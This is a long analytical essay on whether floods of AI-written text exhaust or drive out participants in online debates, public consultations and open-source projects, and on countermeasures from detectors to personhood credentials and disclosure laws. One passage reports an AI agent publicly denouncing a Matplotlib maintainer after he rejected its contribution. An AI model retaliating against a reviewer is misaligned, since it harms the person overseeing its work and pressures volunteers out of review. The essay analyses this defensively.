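Language models suit troll farms and state campaigns because they can reword one message many times, so that it seems to come from many people. Daepp and colleagues conclude that the main danger is this gain in efficiency, along with easy translation and better evasion of detectors, rather than realistic fakes. Interviews are good evidence of what experienced observers noticed and worried about, but they cannot show whether the public was fooled.

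A flood of posts could drive people out of a debate without a long exchange, by distorting how common a view seems. Someone who thinks nearly everyone disagrees with them may see no point in replying, even if they haven't changed their mind. For this to happen, the posts have to change what people think others believe, and that impression then has to make them speak less.

Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported an experiment with 1,200 participants in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*. They used ChatGPT to reword messages that campaigners had copied and pasted across Twitter. The messages claimed that the 2020 American election was stolen or that an elite was exploiting the COVID-19 pandemic. Some participants saw the reworded messages, some saw identical copies of the originals, and a control group saw unrelated posts.

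Overall, neither version made people significantly more likely to believe the claims. But those who saw the reworded messages gave higher estimates than the control group of how many people accepted the false narrative. For identical copies, the difference from the control group was not statistically significant. The reworded and copied versions did not differ significantly from each other, so these results don't establish that rewording made the messages more effective. Participants were less willing to share the copied posts.

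Repeated messages can change what people think others believe without changing their own beliefs much. A study that measured only people's own beliefs would have missed this effect. Dash and colleagues did not test whether people who felt outnumbered would then go quiet.

### Volume, reach and wearing people down

DC Weekly shows that an operation can quickly increase its output by adopting a language model. But posting more has not reliably meant reaching more people. In Eady and colleagues' data, 1% of the Russian accounts produced 89% of the Russian posts in people's timelines, and most of those posts appeared there because ordinary users had retweeted them. Thousands more accounts like Yermolay would therefore have added very little to the campaign's reach.

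There is little evidence about wearing people down because these campaigns mostly did something else. The Chinese officials avoided arguments, the Russian bots added noise, and the Internet Research Agency sent its typical recipient about as many replies in nine years as a persistent opponent might send in an afternoon. This supports the sceptics in one respect, since experienced propagandists with large staffs evidently preferred other methods. But the campaigns used attrition too little to show that it failed.

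Cheap replies may change that preference. An agency that pays staff by the hour has a good reason not to let them argue all day with one stranger, and a language model removes that reason. But King and colleagues suggest another reason that would remain, which is that arguing with critics can make them angrier and keep people talking about the subject. A state trying to calm millions of people has to worry about that risk. Someone who only wants a dozen neighbours to stop objecting to a building project may not, so the history of state campaigns is probably a poor guide to smaller disputes.

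## Do floods of machine text drive people out?

Governments rarely used their campaigns to exhaust people, so better evidence has to come from people who have spent time on machine-written messages. In most cases, nobody measured how much time they spent, and some of the floods were side effects of attempts to make money.

### Scammers who wrote to machines

The most direct measurements come from research on fraud. Scambaiting means posing as a victim to waste a scammer's time and find out where the money goes. It used to take people hours of typing, but a language model can now write the replies. Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah (2025), in *Send to which account?*, analysed five months of email from a company's system that used ChatGPT for this. The system wrote to 2,638 real scammers, and 1,285 wrote back. About half of the addresses that sent no reply were already out of use.

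The conversations that got going averaged 13.4 messages, counting both sides, and 10.6 days. The medians were lower, at nine messages and 4.4 days.

| Length of conversation | Share of the 1,285 |
|---|---|
| More than 5 messages | 65% |
| More than 10 | 42% |
| More than 20 | 20% |
| More than 100 | 0.3% (four conversations) |

About a third of the conversations ended within five messages, but a fifth had more than 20. The busiest had 206 messages in 56 days.

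The length of the conversations in days overstates how much of the scammers' attention the system used up, because scammers typically took about three hours to reply. One conversation needed 139 days to reach 20 messages. The scammers wrote 9,320 messages, about seven per conversation, averaging 632 characters, or roughly 100 words. If each message took three minutes to write, a scammer spent about 22 minutes on the average conversation, and all the scammers together spent about 466 hours over the five months. Three minutes is a guess and may be too high. About 12% of the replies arrived within a minute, so some scammers were probably pasting prepared text or using software themselves.

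Company staff also had to approve every message before it went out. At 20 seconds per approval, the system's 9,477 messages would have taken about 53 hours, or one hour for every nine that the scammers lost. The approvals may not have helped much. Conversations averaged 14.2 messages when staff could only approve the drafts, compared with 11.7 when they could also edit them. The company used the two methods in different months, so the difference may have another cause, but it doesn't suggest that a machine needs an editor to keep someone writing.

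Siadati and colleagues report that 52% of conversations "remained active" after one day and 13.5% after a week. These figures come from the longest gap between a scammer's replies, so they appear to give the share of scammers who went quiet for that long and then came back. They are easy to misread as drop-out rates, but the median conversation lasted more than four days.

Some frauds take much longer, because the scammer spends weeks building a friendship or romance before mentioning an investment. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes Chatterbox, a system built to converse with these scammers. In one pilot conversation, a scammer posing as a Ukrainian beautician contacted "Jason", a fictional 53-year-old software engineer whose messages came from a language model. After five days they moved to WhatsApp, where they discussed meals, exercise and bedtimes,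 and Jason sent a synthetic selfie. On day 12 the scammer pressed Jason to install a fraudulent trading app. Jason never confirmed installing it, but the conversation continued until the researchers ended it on day 28. The scammer then wrote, "I'm very worried about you". The researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, so others may have been much shorter.

These records come closest to measuring how well a covert bot holds someone's attention. The people messaging the bot had not signed up for a study, nobody paid them to stay until the end, and the software logged the time of every message. In persuasion experiments, by contrast, people have usually agreed to finish the conversation.

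But a scammer has a reason to stay that a debater lacks. A scammer who sees a 1% chance of getting $500 can expect to make $5 on average by continuing, which is decent pay for a few minutes of typing. In the email study, conversations in which the scammer handed over account details averaged 23 messages, and the others averaged seven. Longer conversations leave more time to hand over the details, which explains part of the gap, but the gap also fits the idea that people keep writing when they think money is coming. The bots encouraged that belief by asking where to send the money. A bot in a political argument contradicts people, which might provoke them to continue or make them leave sooner.

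Spokoyny and colleagues cite evidence that victims of human trafficking are forced to do much of the work in long romance and investment scams. Keeping such a person busy may protect someone else's savings, but it doesn't show how long someone free to leave would keep talking.

Neither study followed scammers afterwards to see whether they gave up fraud or moved on to the next target. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) describes what happens once scammers automate their side as largely unexplored, since most evaluations measure only how well a system keeps the conversation going. If both sides used software, a long conversation would no longer mean that anyone had lost time.

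### Volunteers who have to read

Moderators can't ignore a post as easily as debaters can ignore a reply. Travis Lloyd and colleagues at Cornell University interviewed 15 moderators who together oversaw more than 100 Reddit communities. In *Forget AI slop. We're entering our generative smog era*, Boran (2026) reports that the moderators described a "triple threat" of worse content, damage to how members treat each other, and rules that are hard to enforce. They were concerned about machine-written content in general, not only deliberate attacks.

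Interviews like these can show how the work has changed, but not how many hours it takes or how many moderators have quit. Boran also mentions a 50% fall in quality and says 74% see a decline in trust, but gives no source for either figure. Fifteen interviews could not establish these figures for Reddit as a whole. Boran's worst fear is that people will quietly leave communities that are no longer worth the effort, but the column doesn't include a count of people who have left.

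Communities can also stop discussing a subject without losing members. In April 2026 the moderators of r/programming, a large Reddit forum, temporarily banned all content related to language models, citing repetitive posts and poorer discussion. The ban also stopped people with something sensible to say about language models from saying it there, although that was not its aim.

Free software projects have better figures for the time people spend on machine text. The developers of curl, a program that moves data across the internet and runs on billions of devices, used to pay rewards for reports of security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's reports were AI-written junk and that only about one in twenty described a real flaw. The project received about two reports a week, and three or four members of the security team worked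 on each, spending between half an hour and about three hours apiece. On those figures, AI-written junk took up between about 40 minutes and five hours of the team's combined time each week.

The senders were presumably after the reward, not trying to exhaust anyone. Even so, curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026, and Stenberg mentioned the mental toll as well as the wasted time. Five hours a week, shared among several people, is not an overwhelming load. The team seems to have lost patience well before it ran out of time, which is a reason not to judge attrition by hours alone. The developers did not leave, though. They removed the financial incentive and continued to accept reports.

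In February 2026, an AI agent denounced the engineer Scott Shambaugh in a blog post after he rejected its contribution to the graph-drawing software Matplotlib. Volume played no part in this attack. The post singled him out, but that doesn't establish that a person intended the attack. The post made an ordinary refusal riskier, and a volunteer who expected a public attack after every rejection might well stop reviewing contributions. Shambaugh did not fall silent; he spoke to reporters about it. His case is evidence of a new kind of pressure on volunteers, but not yet evidence that they withdraw.

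### Consultations on vapes, heaters and tobacco

Officials who run public consultations have to deal with whatever responses they receive. In autumn 2023 the British government asked the public about smoking and youth vaping, including a proposal to restrict disposable vapes. The government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) attributes 90,835 of the 118,756 responses to bots. Officials noticed that the data did not fit the path a person would have followed through the online form. Many responses were also duplicates sent in rapid succession from a few internet addresses.

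The officials left these responses out, and the government went ahead with its plan to ban disposable vapes. Public health researchers Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore later obtained more details through a freedom of information request and published a paper about the case in October 2026. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports that four out of five valid respondents supported the restrictions. If all 27,921 valid respondents had answered that question, counting the bot responses would have cut support to about 19%.

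This flood was clearly deliberate, though nobody has identified the sender. It probably didn't involve language models, although several journalists attributed it to AI, including Bowthorpe (2026) in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) notes that the flagged responses consisted entirely of ticked boxes and that all but two answered just three questions, so a simple script could have sent them.

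The absence of text also spared the officials a lot of reading. The form had 27 boxes for comments of up to 300 words. If each of the 90,835 fake responses had filled just one box, someone reading 250 words a minute would have needed about 1,800 hours to read them all, or roughly a year of full-time work. Generating that text with GPT-6 Luna would cost about $18. The officials already used software to group similar comments from individuals, so they would not have read every one. But varied, plausible comments would also have been harder to identify as fake than thousands of identical forms.

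Officials in California had much more trouble working out what they had received. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted on rules to phase down gas heaters. The board's agenda items usually attract fewer than ten comments, but this one attracted more than 20,000 emails in opposition. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had generated them through an advocacy company called CiviClick, and he took credit for the campaign in a sponsored article.

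The number of emails made staff suspicious. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that some of the contents were odd too. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Several messages under different names came from the same CiviClick address. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders, but only five replied. Two confirmed their letters, and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of people who knew nothing about their letters could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, so the agency was right to call the check inconclusive.

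It is also uncertain whether AI wrote any of the emails. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reprints the *Los Angeles Times* investigation that uncovered CiviClick's role. Its headline attributes the comments to AI, but its text describes AI's part in the campaign as unclear. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has since denied using AI for the campaign. He had earlier said that the company contacted more than half a million people. If so, a response rate of about 4% would produce 20,000 emails, which is plausible for a real campaign. That would not explain why some people had never heard of the letters sent in their names. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports that state lawmakers want an investigation.

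The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five and sent them back to a committee. Agency insiders told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, and Klink said they made "a massive difference". But Klink has a business reason to say so, and the board faced other pressures. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, the local gas company had campaigned against them, and a federal prosecutor had threatened legal action. With a margin of two votes, any of these could have decided the outcome. The emails did not silence the rules' supporters, some of whom rallied at the meeting.

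A campaign in North Carolina shows more directly how such messages waste the time of both officials and constituents. Two county commissioners received emails sent through CiviClick about a gas pipeline, which seemed to come from constituents, and wrote personal replies. Takemura writes that the constituents hadn't sent the emails and had no idea what the commissioners were talking about.

The clearest case of machine-written text in a consultation is the European Union's 2026 request for comments on stricter tobacco rules. It drew about 88,000 responses in a month, while similar consultations usually get fewer than 1,000. Journalists at the Dutch outlets Pointer and NOS analysed 65,000 of the responses. According to the National Committee Against Smoking's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026), the journalists classed 22,500, or 35%, as entirely AI-generated,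 and most of those came from a tool provided by the tobacco company Philip Morris International. DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* puts the share at about 30% and says the journalists used Pangram's detector.

This campaign was deliberate too, but it relied on real people. Posters in tobacco shops carried a code that led customers to the tool. They answered a few questions, and it wrote a response in the first person for them to submit. Of the eleven concerns on offer, only one favoured stricter rules. At least 50 of the responses included objections to regulation that the customer hadn't picked. The company told Eunews (2026) that the tool helped people take part and that its critics wanted to silence them. That defence has some force for smokers who agreed with every word, but not for those whose responses contained arguments they hadn't chosen.

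DutchNews' *Philip Morris rebuked over AI campaign against EU tobacco rules* reports that the Dutch advertising watchdog later reprimanded the company, but for breaking a ban on tobacco advertising. The campaign's effect on the law is not yet clear, because the journalists exposed the campaign while the European Commission was still revising its directives.

*Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments*, an American review that predates ChatGPT, concluded that such comments were not a crisis for federal rulemaking and reported no known widespread harm. The British case supports that view, since officials caught the flood and ignored it. The Californian case is less reassuring because the agency still could not tell real letters from fake ones months after the vote. None of these investigations counted people who would have commented but decided it was pointless.

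### People who were just taking part

Terry Hughes, a coral researcher at James Cook University in Australia, lost time to bots whose posts weren't directed at him. He used to check Twitter every day for posts about the Great Barrier Reef. In January 2024 he found hundreds of accounts posting slightly different versions of the same expression of surprise about farm runoff. A month later, similar accounts were posting about marine debris. Some people suspected a campaign to distract attention from climate change.

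Timothy Graham, who studies bot networks at the Queensland University of Technology, offered a more mundane explanation in ABC News' *Twitter is becoming a 'ghost town' of bots*. He suggested that cryptocurrency bots were building up followers and a posting history so that their owners could sell the accounts or use them for something else. The bots were replying to one another, probably with no human supervision. If that is right, the flood was automated but not aimed at Hughes or the reef. Hughes still spent time trying to work out what the accounts were doing, and Graham said that such effort "just chews up attention".

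Hughes complained that the bots waste everyone's time, but the report doesn't record how much of his time they took or whether he posted less afterwards. His experience doesn't fit the earlier calculation of time spent on replies, because he had no replies to answer. Someone who knows a subject well may spend longer than a casual reader on strange posts about it, because the expert wants to know who is behind them.

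Experiments can control what people see. Vuk and colleagues ran two, with more than 4,000 people in all, that come close to testing whether floods of machine text drive people out. In both, they added a bot to group discussions. Some groups saw the bot labelled as an AI, while others saw only the name "Alex", as if it were another member. The unlabelled bot resembles a covert one, although it was polite and posted only three times.

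The bot did not change the researchers' measure of how evenly people took part, but this measure could not have detected a general withdrawal. It divided each person's number of comments by their group's average, so the ratios would have stayed the same if everyone in a group had written half as much. Better evidence that people remained engaged is that participants in groups with the bot mentioned more distinct arguments on average in both experiments.

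People rated their opportunity to take part lower only in the second experiment, and all four effects were small. The drop was 0.14 standard deviations when the bot posed as an ordinary participant and 0.12 when it was labeled as an AI participant. It was slightly larger when the bot acted as a moderator, at 0.20 without an AI label and 0.16 with one. The label seems to have made little difference, and people may simply have disliked the interruptions.

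AI can also draw people into debate. Vuk and colleagues cite earlier research in which conversational software increased women's participation in online debates, and another study in which suggestions for rewording messages improved how people rated political conversations. The designers of both tools wanted the discussion to go well. People's reactions to ten minutes with a helpful bot are weak evidence of how they would react to a month with one that answers every post and never concedes a point.

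### A study that could show people leaving

None of this research shows covert bots causing people to leave a political debate. To test whether they can, researchers could set up small forums for people who already argue about a subject such as housing or immigration, and run them for two months. Everyone would agree beforehand that some members might be software. This warning would make people more suspicious than usual, but equally in every forum, so it could not explain a difference between forums. Getting their consent would also avoid the main objection to the Zurich experiment, which was that its participants had not consented.

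The researchers would then randomly assign each forum to one of three conditions. Some forums would have no bots. In others, bots would persistently reply to members on one side of the dispute, chosen by coin toss. In the rest, paid people would send that side the same number of replies. If members left the second and third kinds of forum at the same rate, the number of replies would matter, and bots would make a difference only by making replies cheaper.

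To separate attrition from persuasion, the researchers would need to ask members for their opinions before and after, and compare how much the two sides post. They should also ask what members think other people believe, in case people go quiet because they feel outnumbered, an effect called the spiral of silence.

The researchers would have to count everyone on the initial list, including people who deleted their accounts. They could not make payment depend on posting, or people would keep posting for the money, as scammers do. They also should not count a few days of silence as leaving, because about one in seven scammers in the email study seems to have gone quiet for more than a week and then replied again. They would therefore have to keep watching for several weeks after the bots stopped.

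If 10% of members would normally stop posting during the two months and bots raised this to 15%, the study would need nearly 700 targeted people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It might need twice as many because members of the same forum influence one another. If the bots mainly drove out the few people who answer everything, the overall rate of leaving might barely change, so the researchers would need to identify those people before the bots arrived.

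A platform could learn much of this without running any bots. When it finds a network of covert accounts, it can see whom they replied to and when each of those people last posted, including those who have since left. It could compare them with people who had been just as active and had argued the same side in the same threads, but happened to get no replies from the accounts.

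## Can platforms and laws make flooding expensive again?

Platforms have mostly acted without waiting for such evidence. Some let readers and moderators discard machine text without answering it. Others try to make accounts or messages take more money or effort from the sender, and laws in Europe and California allow penalties for concealing the use of a bot. Nearly all of these measures also burden honest users, so the test is how much more they burden someone who floods a debate.

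### Rules against machine text

In March 2026, Hacker News added a rule to its guidelines: "Don't post generated comments or AI-edited comments." The rule doesn't cover the articles that users link to. Enforcement relies largely on users flagging comments and on moderators' judgement. Some months later, the moderator dang wrote that the rule exists but that how to enforce it is "a separate question". Dang planned to ask users why they flagged a post, with suspected AI text as one of the choices.

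LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, originally required people who used AI to help them write to spend at least one minute on every 50 words (LessWrong). At that rate, a 226-word comment, the median length in the Zurich experiment, would take four and a half minutes, so a person could post about 13 an hour. Nobody could check whether people followed the rule. The policy also told people to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant, which in practice banned most AI text. The moderators later admitted that they had enforced this ban fairly consistently against new users but very inconsistently against established ones.

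LessWrong's newer rules require authors to put text that a model wrote or substantially revised into a marked block that names the model. Software rejects posts that score above a threshold on an AI-text detector, including posts by established users. The moderators justify these rules by treating writing as testimony. In their view, an author who is asked why they are so sure of a claim shouldn't have to answer that a model wrote the sentence and that they aren't sure at all.

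The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, used to ask authors to disclose their use of AI. Careful authors disclosed more than they needed to, such as help with research, while others posted low-effort machine text and claimed to have edited it heavily. Since 3 July, the site has scanned every new post with Pangram's detector and either labelled it "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written", or left it unlabelled. The moderators chose broad bands to avoid relying on exact scores, and set them so that some posts with a little AI writing get no label. Authors can write to the moderators to dispute a label. They can also see the label before posting, which is fair to honest authors but lets others reword a draft until the label disappears.

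Wikipedia's editors discuss changes to articles and settle disputes on talk pages. According to Wikipedia's information page on large language models, editors may strike out or collapse comments that a model obviously generated, and people who keep posting them may be blocked. Under the AI Cleanup guide, editors should collapse a discussion that such comments have disrupted and ask the person who posted them to make the argument in their own words.

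| Site | Rule for comments | How the site enforces its AI rules | Help with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News | no generated or AI-edited comments | flags and moderators' judgement | discouraged, even for grammar |
| LessWrong | AI text belongs in marked blocks | a detector rejects posts; moderators judge doubtful cases | light editing allowed |
| EA Forum | authors asked to disclose AI writing | a detector labels posts but not comments | allowed |
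| Wikipedia talk pages | no comments written by a model | editors collapse comments; repeat offenders risk a block | grammar checks and word translation allowed |

These rules save the most time when they spare people from arguing about content. Since March 2026, Wikipedia has barred editors from adding model-written text to articles, under a guideline that editors overwhelmingly supported in a discussion among more than 40 of them (Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). Editors who are reasonably certain that a model wrote a passage can act without finding a specific error, and anyone who wants to keep the passage has to show that it meets the site's standards. Stack Overflow's moderators had reached the same position in 2022. This approach is probably the most effective answer to Brandolini's law, because it gives the work back to the person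 who pasted the text.

Enforcing rules against machine-written text depends on recognising it, and the automatic checks mostly cover posts. People exhaust each other in the comments, where enforcement relies on someone noticing the machine-written text, and readers are poor at that. A covert bot can break the rules without penalty until somebody spots it. The rules should work better against colleagues, spammers and careless users, who often don't hide what they are doing and may stop when asked.

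### Writers who need help with their English

The Hacker News rule covers edited comments as well as generated ones. Dang says this was meant to protect people writing in a second language, though it seems harsh on them. When they use ChatGPT to correct a comment's grammar, other users attack them for posting AI text, so dang wanted to warn them beforehand. In an earlier comment, dang said the site would be better off with their original wording, but that a newcomer nervous about their English couldn't know that.

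A LessWrong user argued the opposite in *Are the LLM-writing rules here fair to non-native speakers?* To avoid any appearance of AI use, the user wrote without any help and apologised in advance for the grammar mistakes. A sympathetic commenter called the rules unfair because readers tend to take broken English as a sign of weaker thinking, even when they try to be rational. Detectors may add to the unfairness by flagging second-language writers more often.

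The reply makes a valid point that dang's reassurance doesn't address. A forum that promises to welcome imperfect English still can't make readers find such English persuasive. In a dispute, the more fluent side gains from such a rule even if moderators enforce it perfectly.

Moderators also notice an unrepresentative sample of AI-edited comments. A user who replied to dang pointed out that good uses of AI editing go unnoticed, so the obvious cases may be a small minority.

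Allowing light editing seems the better compromise, although nobody can define it precisely. LessWrong's footnote on what counts as substantial editing reads "We'll know it when we see it." Neel Nanda, who researches how AI models work internally, dictates drafts, has a model tidy them and edits the result. He thought the new policy would require AI labels on several widely read posts. The moderators replied that the posts were fine and that the detector had scored them at zero. A well-known author can get that answer in an afternoon, but a newcomer may leave if the software rejects their first post.

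Wikipedia's page recommends that people with limited English use a translation program instead of a chatbot. It warns that both make mistakes and that a chatbot may change the intended meaning. Posting the original alongside the translation would let readers check the translation, with little extra work for anyone.

### Checking accounts on Reddit

Reddit regulates accounts more than text. On 25 March 2026 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, published a plan headed "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", as PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) reported. Permitted bots now carry an "[App]" label on their profiles. If an account behaves like software, for example by posting too fast, Reddit may ask for proof that a person runs it. The company said it was already removing about 100,000 accounts a day, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*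 (2026).

Most Reddit users never face a check. Those who do can use a passkey, a login approved on the user's own device, often with a fingerprint or face scan. Huffman conceded in a post, quoted in Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*, that a passkey shows only that "a human probably did something". The same person could be approving fifty other accounts. Reddit also considered World ID, which relies on a body scan. Huffman called government identity documents the least secure and least private option, for use where the law requires them.

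Reddit accounts that fail its human verification check may face restrictions, but people who pass can still post as much machine-written text as before. Reddit CEO Steve Huffman called AI writing "annoying" but part of how people will communicate, and said the current aim was to ensure that a real person was behind each account (Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*).

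Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) argues that the accounts in the Zurich experiment would have passed a check for a human, because each had a researcher behind it. That seems right, and it is a weakness of checking accounts instead of banning them. Reddit removed most of those accounts as ordinary fakes. If it had asked them for a passkey instead, a researcher could have approved the request in seconds and kept posting.

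Replacement accounts are cheap. In November 2026, Novaknown found new Reddit accounts on sale for 9.3 cents and accounts registered in 2022 for 55.5 cents. At the lower price, replacing all 100,000 accounts that Reddit says it removes each day would cost about $9,300. That sum is spread over every spammer on the site, most of whom presumably aren't trying to win an argument. When an account is removed, a flooder also loses time and any reputation the account had built up.

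There is little evidence yet of what the checks have achieved. Reddit published figures on blocked spam in July, reported in Chen's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026), but they cover January to March, almost entirely before the plan. Volunteer community moderators made more than 52% of removals in the second half of 2025, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). But moderation is open to marketers too, and the same article describes some who had become moderators by creating their own communities.

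In October, Reddit announced a plan to make logging in the norm. About 78 million of its 130 million daily visitors had been reading without logging in, according to *Reddit plans to make logins the norm* (Rijo, 2026). The plan concerns reading, and people flooding the site already needed accounts to post.

The link-sharing site Digg closed in March 2026, shortly after its relaunch, and Engadget attributes the closure to bot-driven spam. Digg's management said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts without solving the problem, and that it was also hard to draw people away from larger sites. A young site is especially vulnerable to spam because it has few regular members whose history could show newcomers which votes and comments to trust.

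### Proving personhood without giving a name

A passkey doesn't show whether fifty accounts belong to one person or fifty. Proof of personhood is meant to do that, ideally without revealing who anyone is. Under the two requirements in *Personhood credentials* (Steven Adler and colleagues, 2024), an issuer should give each person at most one credential, and nobody should be able to use it to trace what that person does online, even if the issuer and the websites share their records.

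Cryptography can satisfy both requirements, even though they seem to conflict. The issuer, perhaps a government office, checks once that someone is a real person who has not yet received a credential. The person's phone creates and stores a secret number. The issuer adds a matching public number to a list of valid credentials without seeing the secret.

When the person joins a forum, the phone proves that it holds the secret behind one of the numbers on the list, without revealing which. Such a proof is called a zero-knowledge proof. The phone also combines the secret with the forum's name to calculate a pseudonym:

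pseudonym = *F*(secret, name of the site)

The function *F* always gives the same result for the same person and site, so a second account on that forum would have the same pseudonym as the first, and the forum could refuse it. A different site gets a different pseudonym, and nobody can work backwards from either pseudonym to the secret. The forum can therefore limit each credential to one account without learning whose account it is.

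The credential can't show who wrote a comment. Its holder can paste in a model's replies all day, or let an AI agent use the account. People could also rent out credentials, and thieves could steal them. As an invented example, suppose someone rents a credential for $20 a month and posts as often as the forum allows. If the limit is 50 comments a day, each comment costs about 1.3 cents. If it is five, each costs about 13 cents. A credential therefore deters flooding mainly when the forum also limits how much each account can post.

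Requiring a new fingerprint or face scan for every session would make credentials harder to rent out, because the owner would have to be present. It would also burden everyone else and exclude people who can't use the scanner. A person could also hold a credential from each of several issuers, so a forum that accepts ten issuers might admit ten accounts per person.

Credentials that limit each person to one account keep flooders out, but they also make mistaken bans more serious. At present, someone wrongly banned from a forum can open a new account. With these credentials, the ban could last for life. AskHistorians has banned real people by mistake, so a forum that adopted the credentials would need a much better appeals process than most volunteers can run.

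Proof of personhood could reduce suspicion more than it reduces volume. If people stay out of debates because they doubt that the other participants are real, even imperfect proof may bring some of them back. It would also help residents whose council dismisses a thousand angry comments as the work of bots, since they could prove that they are a thousand people without giving the council their names.

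### Charging for comments

With a fee of one cent per comment, posting ten comments would cost 10 cents and posting 100,000 would cost $1,000, enough to deter a hobbyist. In 2021, New York's attorney general reported that a college student had used software to file about 7.7 million comments in the 2017 net neutrality consultation. At that rate, the student would have paid about $77,000.

A one-cent fee per comment wouldn't deter a state. Ten million comments would cost $100,000 in fees, and Musser estimates that troll farms were already paying human writers about 44 cents a post. Even with the fee, an automated post would cost them roughly a fortieth of that.

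A one-cent fee would also do little to protect an individual target. In the earlier calculation, about ten replies use up an hour for someone who answers half of what they get. The fee for those ten replies would be 10 cents. To make the sender pay $15, the value R Street puts on a volunteer's hour, the forum would have to charge more than $1.50 a comment, and hardly anyone would pay that to take part in an argument. The defender would also have to pay for each answer, spending half as much as the sender. Small fees therefore protect forums and consultations from huge floods much better than they protect one person from a determined opponent.

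Payment also excludes people, because some have no bank card and ten cents is worth more in some countries than in others. Paying by card also reveals the commenter's identity to someone, which may worry a critic of the government more than the price. These problems support Philosophy Bear's complaint that charging for posts would make the internet less democratic.

A refundable deposit would be easier on honest users. Suppose a forum takes $1 with each comment and returns it after a month unless moderators find that a covert bot wrote it. If they catch 90% of machine comments and wrongly penalise 1% of human ones, a comment costs a flooder 90 cents on average and a person one cent. If they rely on a tool as poor as the detector that failed on posts about disasters, a person loses 38 cents per comment on average, almost as much as the 39 cents a flooder loses.

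An organised group could also abuse deposits by reporting an opponent's comments in the hope that moderators would keep the money, and someone who can't afford to lose a few dollars would stop posting. A forum that kept the deposits would have a financial incentive to label too many commenters as bots, so it would be better to give the money to a charity.

### Charging in computing time

Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring computation instead of a fee to send email in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992). Before sending an email, the sender's computer would have to solve a moderately hard puzzle tied to that message and recipient. The recipient's computer could check the answer almost instantly. Someone who sent a few emails would barely notice, but a spammer would need a great deal of computing power.

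Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton argued in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004) that a puzzle hard enough to stop spammers would also prevent many legitimate senders from getting their mail out. Spammers often used hijacked computers, so they didn't pay for the processing.

The same problem arises with comments because rented computing is cheap. Suppose each comment requires ten seconds of work on a processor that rents for three cents an hour. Posting 100,000 comments would take about 278 hours of processing and cost just over $8. To match a fee of one cent per comment, the puzzle would have to run for 20 minutes, and longer on an old phone, whose owner is probably less able to afford a faster one. Puzzles may still stop the crudest scripts, but they are a weak defence against anyone prepared to spend a few dollars.

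### Slowing everyone down

Rate limits restrict how often an account can post, and they don't affect most people because most people post little. With a limit of ten comments a day, someone who wants to post 100,000 in a day needs 10,000 accounts. At the prices Novaknown found, these would cost $930 if new or $5,550 if registered in 2022, about as much as a fee of one to six cents per comment. Someone who can spread the comments over a month needs only about 330 accounts, which would cost roughly $31 if new and none were banned. Rate limits therefore work best where a debate is short or where the platform quickly removes the accounts.

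An overall limit does little to protect an individual, because one account can still fill that person's hour with its ten replies a day. A limit on replies to the same person would be more useful. If each account could send someone only two replies a day, filling that hour would take five accounts. Five accounts don't cost much, but a moderator can more easily notice five strangers pursuing the same person than one who writes at length.

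Outnumbered people are the most likely to hit a comment limit innocently. If 20 opponents can each post ten comments, they can post 200 in total, while the person they are arguing with can post only ten. A forum could exempt replies to comments addressed to the person replying, though a bot could then evade the limit by replying to comments from an allied account.

Limits on how much each person can post may also reduce the total less than their designers hope. The preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before journals review them, capped each submitter at two papers a month from 1 October 2026. Submissions still rose about 4%, from 40,363 in September to 42,152 in October, Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They might have risen further without the cap, so the increase doesn't show that it failed. But if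 most of the growth comes from many people who each submit a paper or two, a cap on individuals can't stop it. Nor could a cap stop thousands of ordinary forum members from each using a model to write one long comment.

### Laws against hidden bots

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. AI providers must design their systems so that people know when they are dealing with one, unless it is obvious. They must also mark generated text in a way that software can detect, although providers whose systems were already on the market got a few extra months. Anyone who uses AI professionally to publish text informing the public about matters of public interest must disclose that they used AI, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

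The exception for reviewed text might still make flooding more expensive, even though it looks like a loophole. On Musser's figures, human review raises the cost of a short machine-written post from a tiny fraction of a cent to about eight cents. A company that paid for genuine review to avoid the label would still spend far less than it would on human writers. But it might instead pay someone to approve drafts without reading them, and it is unclear how many comments in an argument count as text that informs the public.

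California's bot disclosure law, which took effect in July 2019, is much narrower. It prohibits using an undisclosed bot to mislead Californians about its artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive them in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. Using a bot to argue with residents about a bus lane for a month doesn't break the law. Neither does sending a flood of machine-written letters to an air quality board, because a board's vote isn't an election. AB 410, introduced in 2025, proposed widening the law to require bots to identify themselves at the start of a conversation and answer truthfully when asked whether they were bots.

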